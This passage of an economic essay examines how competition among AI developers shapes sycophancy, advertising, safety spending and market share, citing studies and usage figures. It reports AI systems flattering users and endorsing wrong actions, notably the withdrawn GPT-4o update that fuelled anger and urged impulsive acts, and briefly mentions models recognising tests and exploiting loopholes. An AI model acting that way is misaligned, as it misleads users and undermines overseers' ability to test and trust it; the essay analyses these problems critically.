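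Each audience member also had to choose one of two messages, so one side could gain only what the other lost. When models trained by the two methods competed with each other, the average advantage of one over the other was less than 2 percentage points in every task. If two sellers both trained their models, each would probably still end up with about half the customers, but with more misleading pitches.

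The training didn't involve a rival company, since both messages came from the same model. A monopolist that trained its model on customers' choices would get much the same result. The experiment therefore shows what training for approval can do to a model, but not whether competition makes companies train their models this way.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem arose in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, recognised the problem by 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

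User approval affected the update twice. During training, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

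OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users like the model in trials.

This is direct evidence that a developer can release a worse product by following its users' approval. It is weaker evidence about competition, because OpenAI's account mentions no rival or deadline. OpenAI also withdrew a version that had done well with users in trials, and a company that cared only about approval ratings would not have done so as quickly. Users' feedback after the release helped OpenAI see the problem, so approval in a short trial poorly predicted even what users would think a few days later.

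### Whether users prefer flattery and come back for it

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 language models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. When users of an online forum had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51 per cent of cases. The withdrawn update did not cause this, at least in GPT-4o, because the version tested was from November 2024, according to the study's 2025 preprint.

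In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model, which endorsed what some of them had done and disapproved of what others had done. People who got the endorsement were more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the model more. The likelihood they reported of using it again for similar questions was about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, or 13 per cent.

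Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. But their experiments compared praise with disapproval and had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral answers as agreement. The experiments show that people would rather hear that they were right than that they were wrong, but not how much a developer gains by making a balanced assistant more flattering. People's stated intentions may also differ from what they do.

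In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, without telling them which was which, and then choose the one they would most like to continue with. Just over half (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic assistant. These people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

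A majority preference for flattery is a strong reason for one developer to offer it, but a weaker reason for all of them to. If three developers each offered a different style and people chose as they did in the study, the developer offering the sycophantic style would get 54.6 per cent of users. If two offered that style, they would get about 27 per cent each. The third could get up to 45 per cent with a neutral or challenging assistant, if everyone who had rejected flattery accepted it.

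Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned 1,364 people to use a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or no assistant, for three weeks. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it over time, and they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they didn't spend less time with others.

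The difference in satisfaction is small, but developers' usual measures would miss this kind of harm. Someone who finds their friends a little less satisfying has no reason to blame a chat assistant, and may like the assistant more. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction might not help, because users can become more satisfied with the product while their lives get slightly worse.

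Other evidence suggests that flattery stops helping beyond a certain point. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions as the default. When a simulated user pressed the model to change its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the default version 59.6 per cent, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent.

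Nearly 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the default version. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly either, so people who preferred the more agreeable versions did not seem to be worse off in that task.

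These results give a developer that follows ratings little reason to make the default more flattering and some reason not to make it more candid. This may be because earlier training for approval had already made the default agreeable enough. If so, ratings may keep sycophancy at a certain level rather than continually increase it. But the experiments were short, and people may value candour more once they have acted on bad advice.

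### Advertising in ChatGPT and its rivals

OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT with adult users in the United States. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned of a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy or where to go on holiday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI now argued that advertising would let more people use its models without paying. Estimates from a year earlier put the share of paying users at about 5 per cent.

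OpenAI's advertising business grew quickly. In September 2026, the company began testing sponsored agents, which represent businesses. On 21 October, it said that it was expanding ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries, bringing the total to 89, and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI was on course for $2.5 billion in booked advertising revenue for the year. In October, OpenAI also announced ads with pictures, which it would first test beside ChatGPT's image generator in the United States.

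OpenAI has set several limits:

- Advertisements appear only on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription that cost $8 a month in the United States at its launch there.
- OpenAI labels them, keeps them separate from answers and says that they don't influence what ChatGPT tells users.
- It says that it doesn't sell users' data or share their conversations with advertisers. It does use the current conversation to choose an advertisement and, if personalisation is on, some information from the user's other activity in ChatGPT.
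- When it announced the tests, it said it would show no advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

The last limit weakens the link between advertising and the worst kinds of flattery. A distressed user's hours-long conversation with ChatGPT about a family conflict costs OpenAI money and should bring in no advertising revenue. OpenAI could still profit if the user came to rely on ChatGPT and later asked it which sofa to buy.

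None of these limits covers how long a conversation lasts or how often ChatGPT suggests continuing it. Advertising revenue can influence which version of the product OpenAI releases even if the advertisements don't change any answers. OpenAI is working with outside companies to check where advertisements appear, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. That work helps brands avoid unsuitable conversations but doesn't check whether the conversations are good for users.

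OpenAI could also relax its limits on advertising. The Decoder compares ChatGPT with Google Search and YouTube, where it says advertising started out harmless and got out of control under constant pressure for more revenue. OpenAI plans to add more ad formats and more ways for advertisers to buy ads.

Google can earn money from Gemini's users through its other products. In early 2026, it was testing a feature that lets its AI use a person's data from across Google's services, and The Decoder expected this to lead eventually to more targeted advertising. Anthropic depends less on attention because its revenue comes mostly from businesses that pay per use.

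### Whether users leave, and whether a monopolist would do better

Competition could also protect users. People who already use several assistants can easily switch if one starts to waste their time. On this view, a developer that pads its answers or pesters people to continue will lose them to a rival that gives more direct answers.

This is plausible for faults that users recognise, but sycophancy is harder to recognise because many people see it as a merit. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic models as objective, fair or honest. Users are unlikely to leave an assistant over dishonest praise that they believe is honest.

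The effect of removing competition depends on the same distinction. Suppose 100 people each spend 10 hours a month with an assistant funded by advertising, and its developer could pad the answers so that each person needs 11 hours to get the same help. If the developer has no rivals, perhaps 3 users give up on assistants, and total use rises from 1,000 hours to 1,067. If it has a good rival, perhaps another 9 switch, and total use falls to 968. The developer would therefore pad its answers only if it had no good rival.

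Suppose a developer could add flattery that users enjoy, but the resulting lawsuits and lost reputation would cost it as much as 5 users bring in. A monopolist might attract 3 new users this way, so it wouldn't add the flattery. A developer with a rival might attract the same 3 and take another 9 from the rival, so it would. But if the rival did the same, each would gain only 3 users, and both would be worse off than if they had left the flattery out.

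A monopolist would also lose more if its flattery made people distrust AI assistants in general, because it would have no rivals to share the loss. But it would still compete for people's attention with television, social media and everything else they do with their time. And if it relied on advertising, it would have less to fear from users who noticed that it was wasting their time.

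## The case that developers can differ instead of race, including on safety

Developers compete most fiercely when all users want the same thing, but users often want different things. A novelist may enjoy an assistant that makes things up, while a lawyer needs one that never does. If developers specialise, each loses fewer users when a rival gets ahead, so it is under less pressure to release quickly. Some developers also hope to specialise in safety, in which case competing for users would give them a reason to be careful.

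### How much a lead is worth

Suppose two developers divide a market, and one has the better product. A common formula gives the leader's share as

1/(1 + exp(−*a* × lead)),

where exp is the exponential function and *a* measures how closely users agree about quality. With a lead of 0.1, the leader gets 59.9 per cent of the market if *a* is 4, but only 52.5 per cent if *a* is 1. To get 59.9 per cent when *a* is 1, it would need a lead of 0.4.

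In the formula, each user weighs the lead against personal tastes. If tastes hardly differ, *a* is high and a small lead decides most users' choices. At the extreme, the better product takes the whole market, as in a prize race. If *a* is 0, the lead has no effect and the developers split the market equally.

Suppose the market is worth 100, and a developer can get a lead of 0.1 by skipping a month of tests, which raises its expected losses from accidents by 5.

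| | Both test | Both skip tests | Lone developer that skips | Its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 4 | 50 | 45 | 54.9 | 40.1 |
| *a* = 1 | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 47.5 |

*Each developer's earnings*

When users largely agree about quality, each developer earns more by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so both skip them and earn 45. When users disagree more, each earns more by testing, even if its rival skips the tests. The loss from an accident is the same in both rows, but when users disagree more, a developer wins too few of them by hurrying to make up for that loss.

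However, differentiation weakens the reward for any lead, including a lead in safety. If a developer could get the same lead of 0.1 by spending 5 on safer products, it would do so when *a* is 4 but not when *a* is 1.

### Serving the users whom rivals serve badly

Developers can choose how much to differ from one another. *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025) models competition between providers that make predictions for users, such as which film someone would enjoy. Each user picks a provider whose prediction is right for them, choosing at random if there are several. A provider therefore gets every user for whom it alone is right, and half of those for whom one rival is also right.

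Suppose there are 100 users, and the first provider's model is right about 80 of them. If a second provider offers an equally good copy, the two split those 80 users and get 40 each. The second provider could instead offer a model that is right about only 70 users, 50 of whom the first provider also gets right and 20 of whom it gets wrong. The second provider then gets half of the 50 and all of the 20, for a total of 45, and the first provider gets the other 55. The second provider has gained five users with a less accurate model, and every user now has a provider that gets their case right.

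To maximise its share, a provider gives each user a weight in training: 1 if no rival is right about that user, one-half if one rival is, one-third if two are, and so on. It can then train its model by ordinary methods. It needs to know only how many rivals are right about each user, so it doesn't have to see their models.

Einav and Rosenfeld tested this on two datasets on whether criminal defendants were rearrested and one on people's incomes. All providers started with the same model, the most accurate one, and then took turns adjusting to each other. The share of users whom at least one provider got right rose by between 17 and 52 per cent with two providers, depending on the data, and by between 23 and 64 per cent with six. Most of the improvement came within a round or two. In one test with three providers, the provider with the largest share, 36 per cent, was right less than half the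 time, worse than chance, but had 28.5 per cent of the users to itself.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the measure of welfare assumes that users can tell which provider is right. If one provider always answered yes and the other always answered no, one would be right about every user and welfare would be at its maximum, but someone who wanted to know whether a mole was cancerous would learn nothing from them. The assumption is more reasonable for films, where people soon find out whether they like a recommendation. Einav and Rosenfeld suggest that the assumption could describe reputations that form over time, and acknowledge that real users may choose badly and that firms may keep their models private.

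Better information can make users worse off by this measure. In one test with two providers, at least one was right about every user when they could use only two facts about each person. When they could use all the data, at least one was right about only 84 per cent of users. A likely reason is that well-informed providers make fewer mistakes for a rival to exploit, so they have less reason to differ.

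Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, reaches a related conclusion about models that produce content. When many writers use the same model, their work becomes more alike, but writers who compete for readers want something their rivals don't have. A model that scores well on a standard test may therefore be of little use to them if everyone else already has similar output. On this view, competition among AI users leads developers to offer different models.

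### When being first does not pay

If users choose products for particular tasks, a developer that releases first may gain very little. *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI* (Mahmood, 2024) models two firms that release and price their AI models one after the other. It assumes that users keep prompting until they are satisfied, so they compare models by the price per prompt divided by the chance that a prompt succeeds. A developer whose model succeeds twice as often can charge up to twice as much per prompt.

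Suppose half of users want help with code and the other half want help with letters. The first firm's model succeeds half the time at both, and the firm charges 10 cents a prompt. The second firm's model succeeds 60 per cent of the time at code and 50 per cent at letters. The second firm could charge 12 cents and win only the programmers, or match the price of 10 cents and win everyone, since users in Mahmood's model choose the newer product when the two are equally good value. Doubling its users brings in more money than charging an extra 2 cents, so the second firm matches the price and takes the whole market. The first firm can't prevent this by cutting its price, because the second will match any cut.

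The first firm does better if its rival's strengths are more uneven. If the second firm's model succeeds 90 per cent of the time at code but only 30 per cent at letters, that firm can charge 18 cents and win only the coders, or charge 6 cents and win both groups. It earns more by selling only to the coders at 18 cents, so the first firm keeps the letter writers.

In Mahmood's two-task case, the first firm earns nothing at any price if *r* is greater than *s*. The ratio *r* is the second model's relative success rate at its weaker task divided by its relative success rate at its stronger one, and *s* is the share of users who want the stronger task. In both examples *s* is 0.5, while *r* is 0.83 in the first and 0.33 in the second, so the condition holds only in the first. Mahmood concludes that a firm shouldn't release a new kind of product until the product does at least one job much better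 than competing products will. This gives even a developer that doesn't care about safety a commercial reason to wait.

The order in which providers adjust also matters in Einav and Rosenfeld's market. With two providers, the one that adjusted last ended with a share 3.6 percentage points larger on average, because it could see which group of users its rival had gone after. With three or more, the one that adjusted first usually did best, because it could claim a large group for itself and leave the others to compete for the rest.

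Neither model includes switching costs or what an early firm learns from its users, both of which can make a first-mover advantage last. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulates two firms that learn from the users they compete for, and finds that even a small head start in data gives a firm substantial long-term market power. But the simulation also suggests that a head start can be good for users. Experimenting to find better answers hurts a firm's reputation at first, so a firm with a close rival may avoid it, while one with a head start can withstand the harm. Safety testing also loses a firm users in the short run, so a firm with a comfortable lead might be more willing to do it.

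### Business customers that pay for accidents

Businesses that build on AI models have their own reasons to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation.

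Safety training can make these accidents rarer. The provider trains its model first and then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies can add training of their own before they compete for customers. An agency's accident cost per sale is

*b*/*n*<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *n* is the amount of safety training behind its chatbot, *b* is the cost when *n* is 1, and *β* measures how quickly training helps. If *β* is 1, twice as much training halves the cost.

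The agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can profitably sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. Taking sales from rivals, known as business stealing, increases the agency's own profit but not the industry's. Every agency pays for training to win these sales.

| Similarity of the agencies' products | Two agencies | Five agencies |
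|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 107% |

*Safety training above the level that maximises industry profit, calculated from Tsoy's formulas with β = 1, when the agencies do some training themselves. Similarity runs from 0 (unrelated products) to 1 (identical products).*

In this model, agencies spend extra on safety because customers can easily switch between them, so the excess almost disappears when their products are very different.

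Having more competitors doesn't necessarily make each product safer either. Each of five agencies sells less than each of two would, so it saves less by avoiding accidents. At a similarity of 0.5, each of the five gives its chatbot about 17 per cent less safety training than each of two would. The table shows a bigger excess for five agencies only because the level of training that maximises industry profit falls even faster. The excess isn't necessarily wasteful, because training with five agencies at that similarity is still about 3 per cent below what would be best for the industry and its customers together, and that calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers.

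The provider, on the other hand, may do too little training. Suppose that extra training would cost it $1 million and save each of five agencies $300,000. The industry as a whole would gain $500,000. But if the provider can recover only half of the savings through its fees, it would get back $750,000, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would be better off if together they paid the provider more, but each bargains only for itself, after the provider has decided how much training to do.

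The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, the agencies also do training of their own, and quadrupling the provider's training only doubles its value to the agencies. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then does a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit. It does even less if it charges by the token. A legal minimum would increase safety training, but a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

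Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks because they don't fit the model's assumptions. The model assumes that accidents are common enough for more training data to reduce them predictably, that their cost rises in proportion to use, and that the travel agency pays it. A catastrophe might happen without earlier examples to learn from, cost far more than any travel agency could pay, and mostly harm people who were never its customers.

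The model also has only one AI developer, so the competition that raises safety spending is between travel agencies. It doesn't show what would happen if several developers competed to supply those agencies. A second developer could win customers with a safer AI model, but also with a cheaper or more capable one.

### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that competition between developers can improve safety. When it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it hoped that other leading developers would adopt similar policies and create a "race to the top", in which "competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems". The policy required stronger safeguards for more capable models. A developer bound by it would have to solve the safety problems before moving on to a more powerful model, which would give it a commercial reason to do safety research.

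Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also described how one company's example can spread. In his account, if a safety practice attracts customers or talented staff, rivals copy it to avoid looking less responsible. The first company then loses its advantage and has to find another improvement. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has made a more commercial case, comparing a developer that reports its models' flaws to a carmaker that publishes crash tests.

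To see how this would work with the earlier numbers, suppose a developer spends 5 on safety instead of skipping tests, and users value the result as much as a lead of 0.1. If *a* is 4, the developer earns 54.9 and its rival 40.1. The rival then does better to spend 5 as well, and both earn 45. Each would earn 50 if neither spent the money, but a developer that stopped alone would earn only 40.1. A race to the top works like a race to the bottom, except that users reward safety instead of speed.

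The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on rivals having good intentions. Even a developer that cares only about profit would copy the safer one. The argument can also hold if customers don't care about safety but the best researchers prefer to work for careful companies. A developer that sells a safe and successful product makes it harder for others to claim that a safety rule is impossible to follow.

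Developers have imitated each other to some extent. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A race to the top would produce this, but so would pressure from governments. Companies may also depart from their plans when a rival is about to release a better model.

A careful developer has to stay near the front to set an example, which makes it one more competitor. In Gan's prize race, each lab put far more of its computing power into capability research when a third lab joined. A careful developer therefore improves safety overall only if its example helps more than the added competition hurts.

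### Safety that buyers cannot see and harm they do not bear

Users can reward a safer product only if they can recognise it. Suppose they notice a fifth of the improvement in the last example, so that a lead of 0.1 looks like 0.02. At *a* = 4, the safer developer would get 52 per cent of the market instead of 59.9. It would gain 2 and spend 5, so it doesn't make the improvement.

Buyers may not be able to do much better than this, because developers themselves struggle to test models that can recognise tests. Bengio and colleagues add that models also exploit loopholes in the tests, which makes testing harder still. Crash tests are useful to car buyers because they don't have this problem, since a car doesn't behave differently when tested.

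A developer that wants customers to see its safety work may also favor work that is easy to demonstrate over work that matters more. It can easily show that its assistant declines to insult people. Showing that a thief couldn't steal the model is much harder, although the theft of a dangerous model might do far more harm. Independent inspectors could help by testing what buyers can't, as insurers and regulators do for cars. In Han and colleagues' modelled race with sales along the way, making an unsafe firm more likely to be found out also helped, at least in long races.

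Better information doesn't help with harm to third parties. If three-quarters of the harm in Tsoy's model fell on strangers who could not make the travel agencies pay, the agencies would act as if accidents did only a quarter as much harm. With *β* = 1, they would want half as much safety training.

Competition for informed buyers works best at reducing faults that hurt the buyer. A bank has good reason to choose a model that doesn't invent figures or leak its customers' data, but much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger design a biological weapon, because the bank's own employees wouldn't ask for that help.

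### Differing by being more permissive

A developer looking for users whom its rivals serve badly may find people whom those rivals turn away for good reason. In Einav and Rosenfeld's model of a market, a provider gives full weight to a user whom nobody else serves and half weight to one whom a single rival serves. If a fraudster and a schoolteacher pay the same, a fraudster whom every other assistant refuses is worth twice as much as a schoolteacher whom one rival also serves. Many people have good reasons to want fewer refusals, including novelists writing about crime and researchers studying computer viruses. But a product made for them will often be useful to criminals too.

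Competition may also discourage a permissive developer from becoming more careful. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) models two firms whose products make two kinds of error, and customers who differ in which kind bothers them more. The formulas could apply to an assistant that sometimes gives harmful answers and sometimes refuses harmless requests. The table's first row uses the error rates from one of Kumar's examples, and the other rows show what happens if the permissive developer removes some of its errors at no cost.

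| | Permissive: harmful answers | Permissive: needless refusals | Cautious: harmful answers | Cautious: needless refusals | Permissive developer's revenue | Cautious developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 100 | 100 |
| Fewer needless refusals | 20% | 15% | 10% | 30% | 142 | 109 |
| Fewer harmful answers | 15% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 93 | 59 |

*Revenue calculated from Kumar's formulas, with each developer's starting revenue set to 100*

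The permissive developer earns 42 per cent more if it reduces needless refusals, which it already avoids better than its rival. If it reduces harmful answers, it earns 7 per cent less, even though the improvement is free, because the two products become more alike and the developers have to compete harder on price. Kumar finds that, in general, a firm gains by extending its strength and loses by correcting its weakness.

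The cautious developer, by contrast, gains by giving even fewer harmful answers, which supports the idea that safety can be a speciality. But its caution doesn't make its rival more careful. If both developers follow their incentives, the market ends up with one very careful assistant and one very permissive one, and a criminal can still get harmful answers from the permissive one.

When a firm extends its strength, higher prices also leave customers worse off on average, although the firms gain more than the customers lose. Kumar's model leaves out harm to other people, which could turn that overall gain into a loss if the permissive product is dangerous. The model also assumes that customers who care a lot about one kind of error care little about the other. If everyone cared equally about both, the firms couldn't specialise, and only the total number of errors would matter.

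New companies may be especially tempted to be permissive, because they have less reputation to lose. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) ask how much training data a new company needs to overtake an established one. Each company divides its data between improving its model's performance and making it safer. Safety training lowers the model's performance. The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard to protect its reputation, so it gives up more performance.

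As a result, a newcomer can catch up with a limited amount of data even if its rival has an infinite amount. More data only brings the established company closer to the best model its safety standard allows, whereas the newcomer can aim for a model that performs better but is less safe.

When both companies have limited data and the newcomer faces no safety standard, the newcomer's advantage depends on how much data the established company has. If the established company has little, the newcomer needs roughly as much. In a middle range, a 16-fold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement only about eightfold, based on a figure estimated from real language models. Beyond that range, the requirement stops rising.

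If the newcomer has to meet a standard too, it loses some of this advantage. Against a rival with unlimited data, halving the gap between the two standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, or by about fifteen if the gap is already small. Applying the same rules to everyone would therefore make the market safer but harder to enter. Exempting small companies would do the opposite, and the newcomers it helped would succeed partly by being less safe.

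Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that big companies face stricter demands, because many rules apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power and because the public is more likely to discover the faults of a product that millions of people use. Both reasons seem reasonable, but a newcomer that takes many of the established company's users would soon attract the same attention. Its advantage might last only while it is small, though that could still be long enough to push larger rivals into lowering their standards.

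These results depend heavily on whether safety makes a model less useful. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that it does, while Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model worse at its job. Either can be true, depending on the kind of safety. Training a travel agency's chatbot not to invent refund rules makes it more useful to the agency, but training a model not to explain how viruses spread makes it less useful to biologists.

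### Whether buyers react to developers' conduct

Users have left a developer over its conduct. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose in 2026 after OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had just fallen out with the department because it refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. People who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that week could see a clear difference between the companies and act on it within minutes.

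It is harder to tell why they left. Some may have feared what the military would do with an unreliable AI system, which is a safety concern. Others may have opposed all military work, disliked the government of the day, or thought OpenAI had taken advantage of a rival's trouble, and they might have left even if ChatGPT had been the safest assistant available. None of these motives involves how thoroughly OpenAI tests its models.

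The department was also a very large customer, and it wanted fewer restrictions. It rewarded the more permissive supplier, though some members of the public punished that supplier. A developer deciding whether to keep a restriction would have to weigh the value of the contract against that of the users it might lose by dropping the restriction.

A sharp rise in uninstalls can also be a small loss of users. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 normally deletes an app each day, and the number rises to 4 in 1,000 for a week. Uninstalls have quadrupled, but the extra ones add up to only about 2 per cent of users, some of whom may come back or carry on in a web browser. The loss would matter more if the people who left were mostly paying subscribers.

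Users should react differently to safety problems than to political disputes. After a serious data leak or a well-publicised dangerous answer, users of all political views should become more likely to leave, and they should prefer rivals without the same fault. After a political dispute, most of those who leave should be from one political side, and people on the other side might even join. Users who object to the contract itself should also avoid a competitor that has the same kind of contract but attracts less publicity.

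Surveys of business buyers have a similar problem. A manager who says that security matters most in choosing an AI supplier may be thinking about the company's own data, which it would protect out of self-interest. The answer is weak evidence that the company would pay to prevent harm to strangers, and the manager can give it without spending anything. A better survey would ask managers to choose between a cheaper model and one with stronger safeguards. Records of actual purchases, such as those from the model marketplace OpenRouter, would be better still.

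Anthropic presents itself as careful and earns most of its revenue from business customers. That seems to support the race to the top, but it doesn't show that those customers chose Claude for its safety. Many of them use it to write software, and they might have chosen it for the quality of its code even if Anthropic had never mentioned safety. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to find customers who chose Claude when an equally capable but less careful model was available at the same price.

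## Is the pool of users, time and money fixed, and do leaders keep their share?

How much a developer loses by releasing late or testing for longer depends partly on whether its rivals are taking its customers or attracting people who have never used AI.

### Rising users and a falling share

Business Standard reports that in the 25 countries Sensor Tower covers, ChatGPT grew from 1.05 billion monthly users in December 2025 to 1.11 billion in May 2026, while its share fell from 52.8 to 46.4 per cent. Dividing users by share gives about 2.4 billion for ChatGPT, and also for Gemini (662 million users and 27.7 per cent) and Claude (245 million and 10.3 per cent). That is the sum of all the assistants' user counts, so someone who uses two assistants is counted twice in the shares.

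If 100 people all use ChatGPT and 30 of them also start using Claude, ChatGPT's share of the two products' combined user count falls from 100 to 77 per cent, even though it hasn't lost any users.

| | December 2025 | May 2026 | Change | Share in December | Share in May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1,050 | 1,110 | +60 | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 533 | 662 | +129 | 26.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude | 60 | 245 | +185 | 3.0% | 10.3% |
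| All others | 347 | 373 | +26 | 17.4% | 15.6% |
| Sum | 1,990 | 2,390 | +400 | 100% | 100% |

*Millions of monthly users, from Sensor Tower's figures in Business Standard. The sums, the row for other assistants and Gemini's December share are calculated from them.*

ChatGPT would have needed about 150 million more users to keep its share. Claude gained most of the share ChatGPT lost, and Gemini grew only slightly faster than the total.

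About 20 per cent of chatbot users were using at least two apps at the end of 2025, up from 5 per cent two years earlier, according to figures from the data company Apptopia cited in *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026). If the 20 per cent share applied in all 25 countries and nobody used more than two apps, the 2.39 billion users would be about 2 billion separate people, and ChatGPT would reach 56 per cent of them.

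These totals also don't show how many people left and were replaced. ChatGPT's churn rate, the share of its users who stop using it, rose from 12.7 per cent in January to 14.5 per cent in April, as advertisements arrived in the United States. At that rate, an app with 100 users has to attract 14 or 15 new or returning users to stay the same size. Some of the people who left may have moved to a rival, and others may have stopped using AI.

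Website visits show a similar pattern. Between January 2025 and January 2026, monthly visits to ChatGPT rose from 3.8 billion to 5.7 billion, and visits to Gemini rose from 0.27 billion to 2 billion, according to Kantrowitz. ChatGPT's share of their combined visits fell from 93 to 74 per cent, although it added slightly more visits than Gemini did.

Over shorter periods, one assistant sometimes grew while the other shrank. Fortune reports that in December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, Gemini's visits rose by 28 per cent and ChatGPT's fell by about 6 per cent. Gemini gained roughly 0.4 billion visits and ChatGPT lost roughly 0.3 billion, so much of Gemini's gain could have come from ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's visits began to recover in January while Gemini's kept rising, which suggests the loss was at least partly temporary.

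### Signs of saturation

Downloads should slow before user numbers do, because most people download an app only once. Worldwide downloads of AI apps grew by 71 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 26 per cent in the second half, and Sensor Tower projected growth of 7 per cent for the first half of 2026. In Asia, downloads fell by 3.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after 13 quarters of growth. They had peaked in China in March 2025 and in India in October 2025. By August 2026, downloads of the most popular chatbot apps were falling worldwide for the first time, according to Apptopia's monthly brief *GenAI Chatbots* (2026).

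India's figures are harder to interpret because OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave away subscriptions there in late 2025, some of them through telephone companies. Downloads rose from 217 million in the first half of 2025 to 369 million in the second, and Sensor Tower projected a fall to 348 million in the first half of 2026. It also expected Indians to spend 5.82 billion hours on generative AI apps in that half-year, up from 1.66 billion a year before. Existing users were spending far more time on their assistants, even as fewer people installed one for the first time.

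The US chatbot market grew quickly, then almost stopped growing. Blacker (2026), in *Gen AI Chatbots*, reports that the chatbot app market grew by 152 per cent in the year to January 2026, while ChatGPT's share of daily American users fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent. If that growth rate applies to the same users, then for every 100 daily users in January 2025 there were 252 a year later. ChatGPT's daily users would have risen from 69 to 114, an increase of about 65 per cent, even though its share fell by a third.

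Apptopia's June brief, however, reports that ChatGPT's daily American users had fallen by 12 per cent since the start of 2026, while Gemini's had risen by 13 per cent and Claude's by 1,100 per cent, giving Claude roughly 17 per cent of the market. Combining these changes with the January shares shows roughly who gained and lost.

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45 | 40 | −5 |
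| Gemini | 25 | 28 | +3 |
| Claude | 2 | 18 | +16 |
| All others | 28 | 20 | −8 |
| Sum | 100 | 106 | +6 |

*Daily users of chatbot apps in the United States, with the January sum set to 100. Calculated from Apptopia's figures.*

Claude and Gemini together gained 19 while the market grew by 6, so about two-thirds of their gain matches losses at other apps. One of those apps, Microsoft's consumer Copilot, lost 60 per cent of its users.

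Apptopia says that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users, citing a rise in the share of Claude users who also use ChatGPT, from 58.3 per cent in January to 65.8 per cent in May. But Claude grew so fast that the number of its users who don't use ChatGPT rose about tenfold, from 0.6 to 6 on the table's scale. Some of them may have quit ChatGPT, and an overlap figure can't show how many.

Apptopia also says only 3.7 per cent of ChatGPT users were using Claude in May. Together, the two overlap figures imply that Claude had about one-eighteenth as many users as ChatGPT, but Apptopia's daily counts give it nearly half as many. At least one of the overlap figures must cover a different group of people or a different period, so neither is strong evidence about who switched.

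Daily use in the United States kept weakening over the summer. ChatGPT's share rose in June for the first time in eleven months, but only because its daily users fell by less than its competitors' did. According to Apptopia's September brief, annual growth in daily users had slowed in every month of 2026 so far.

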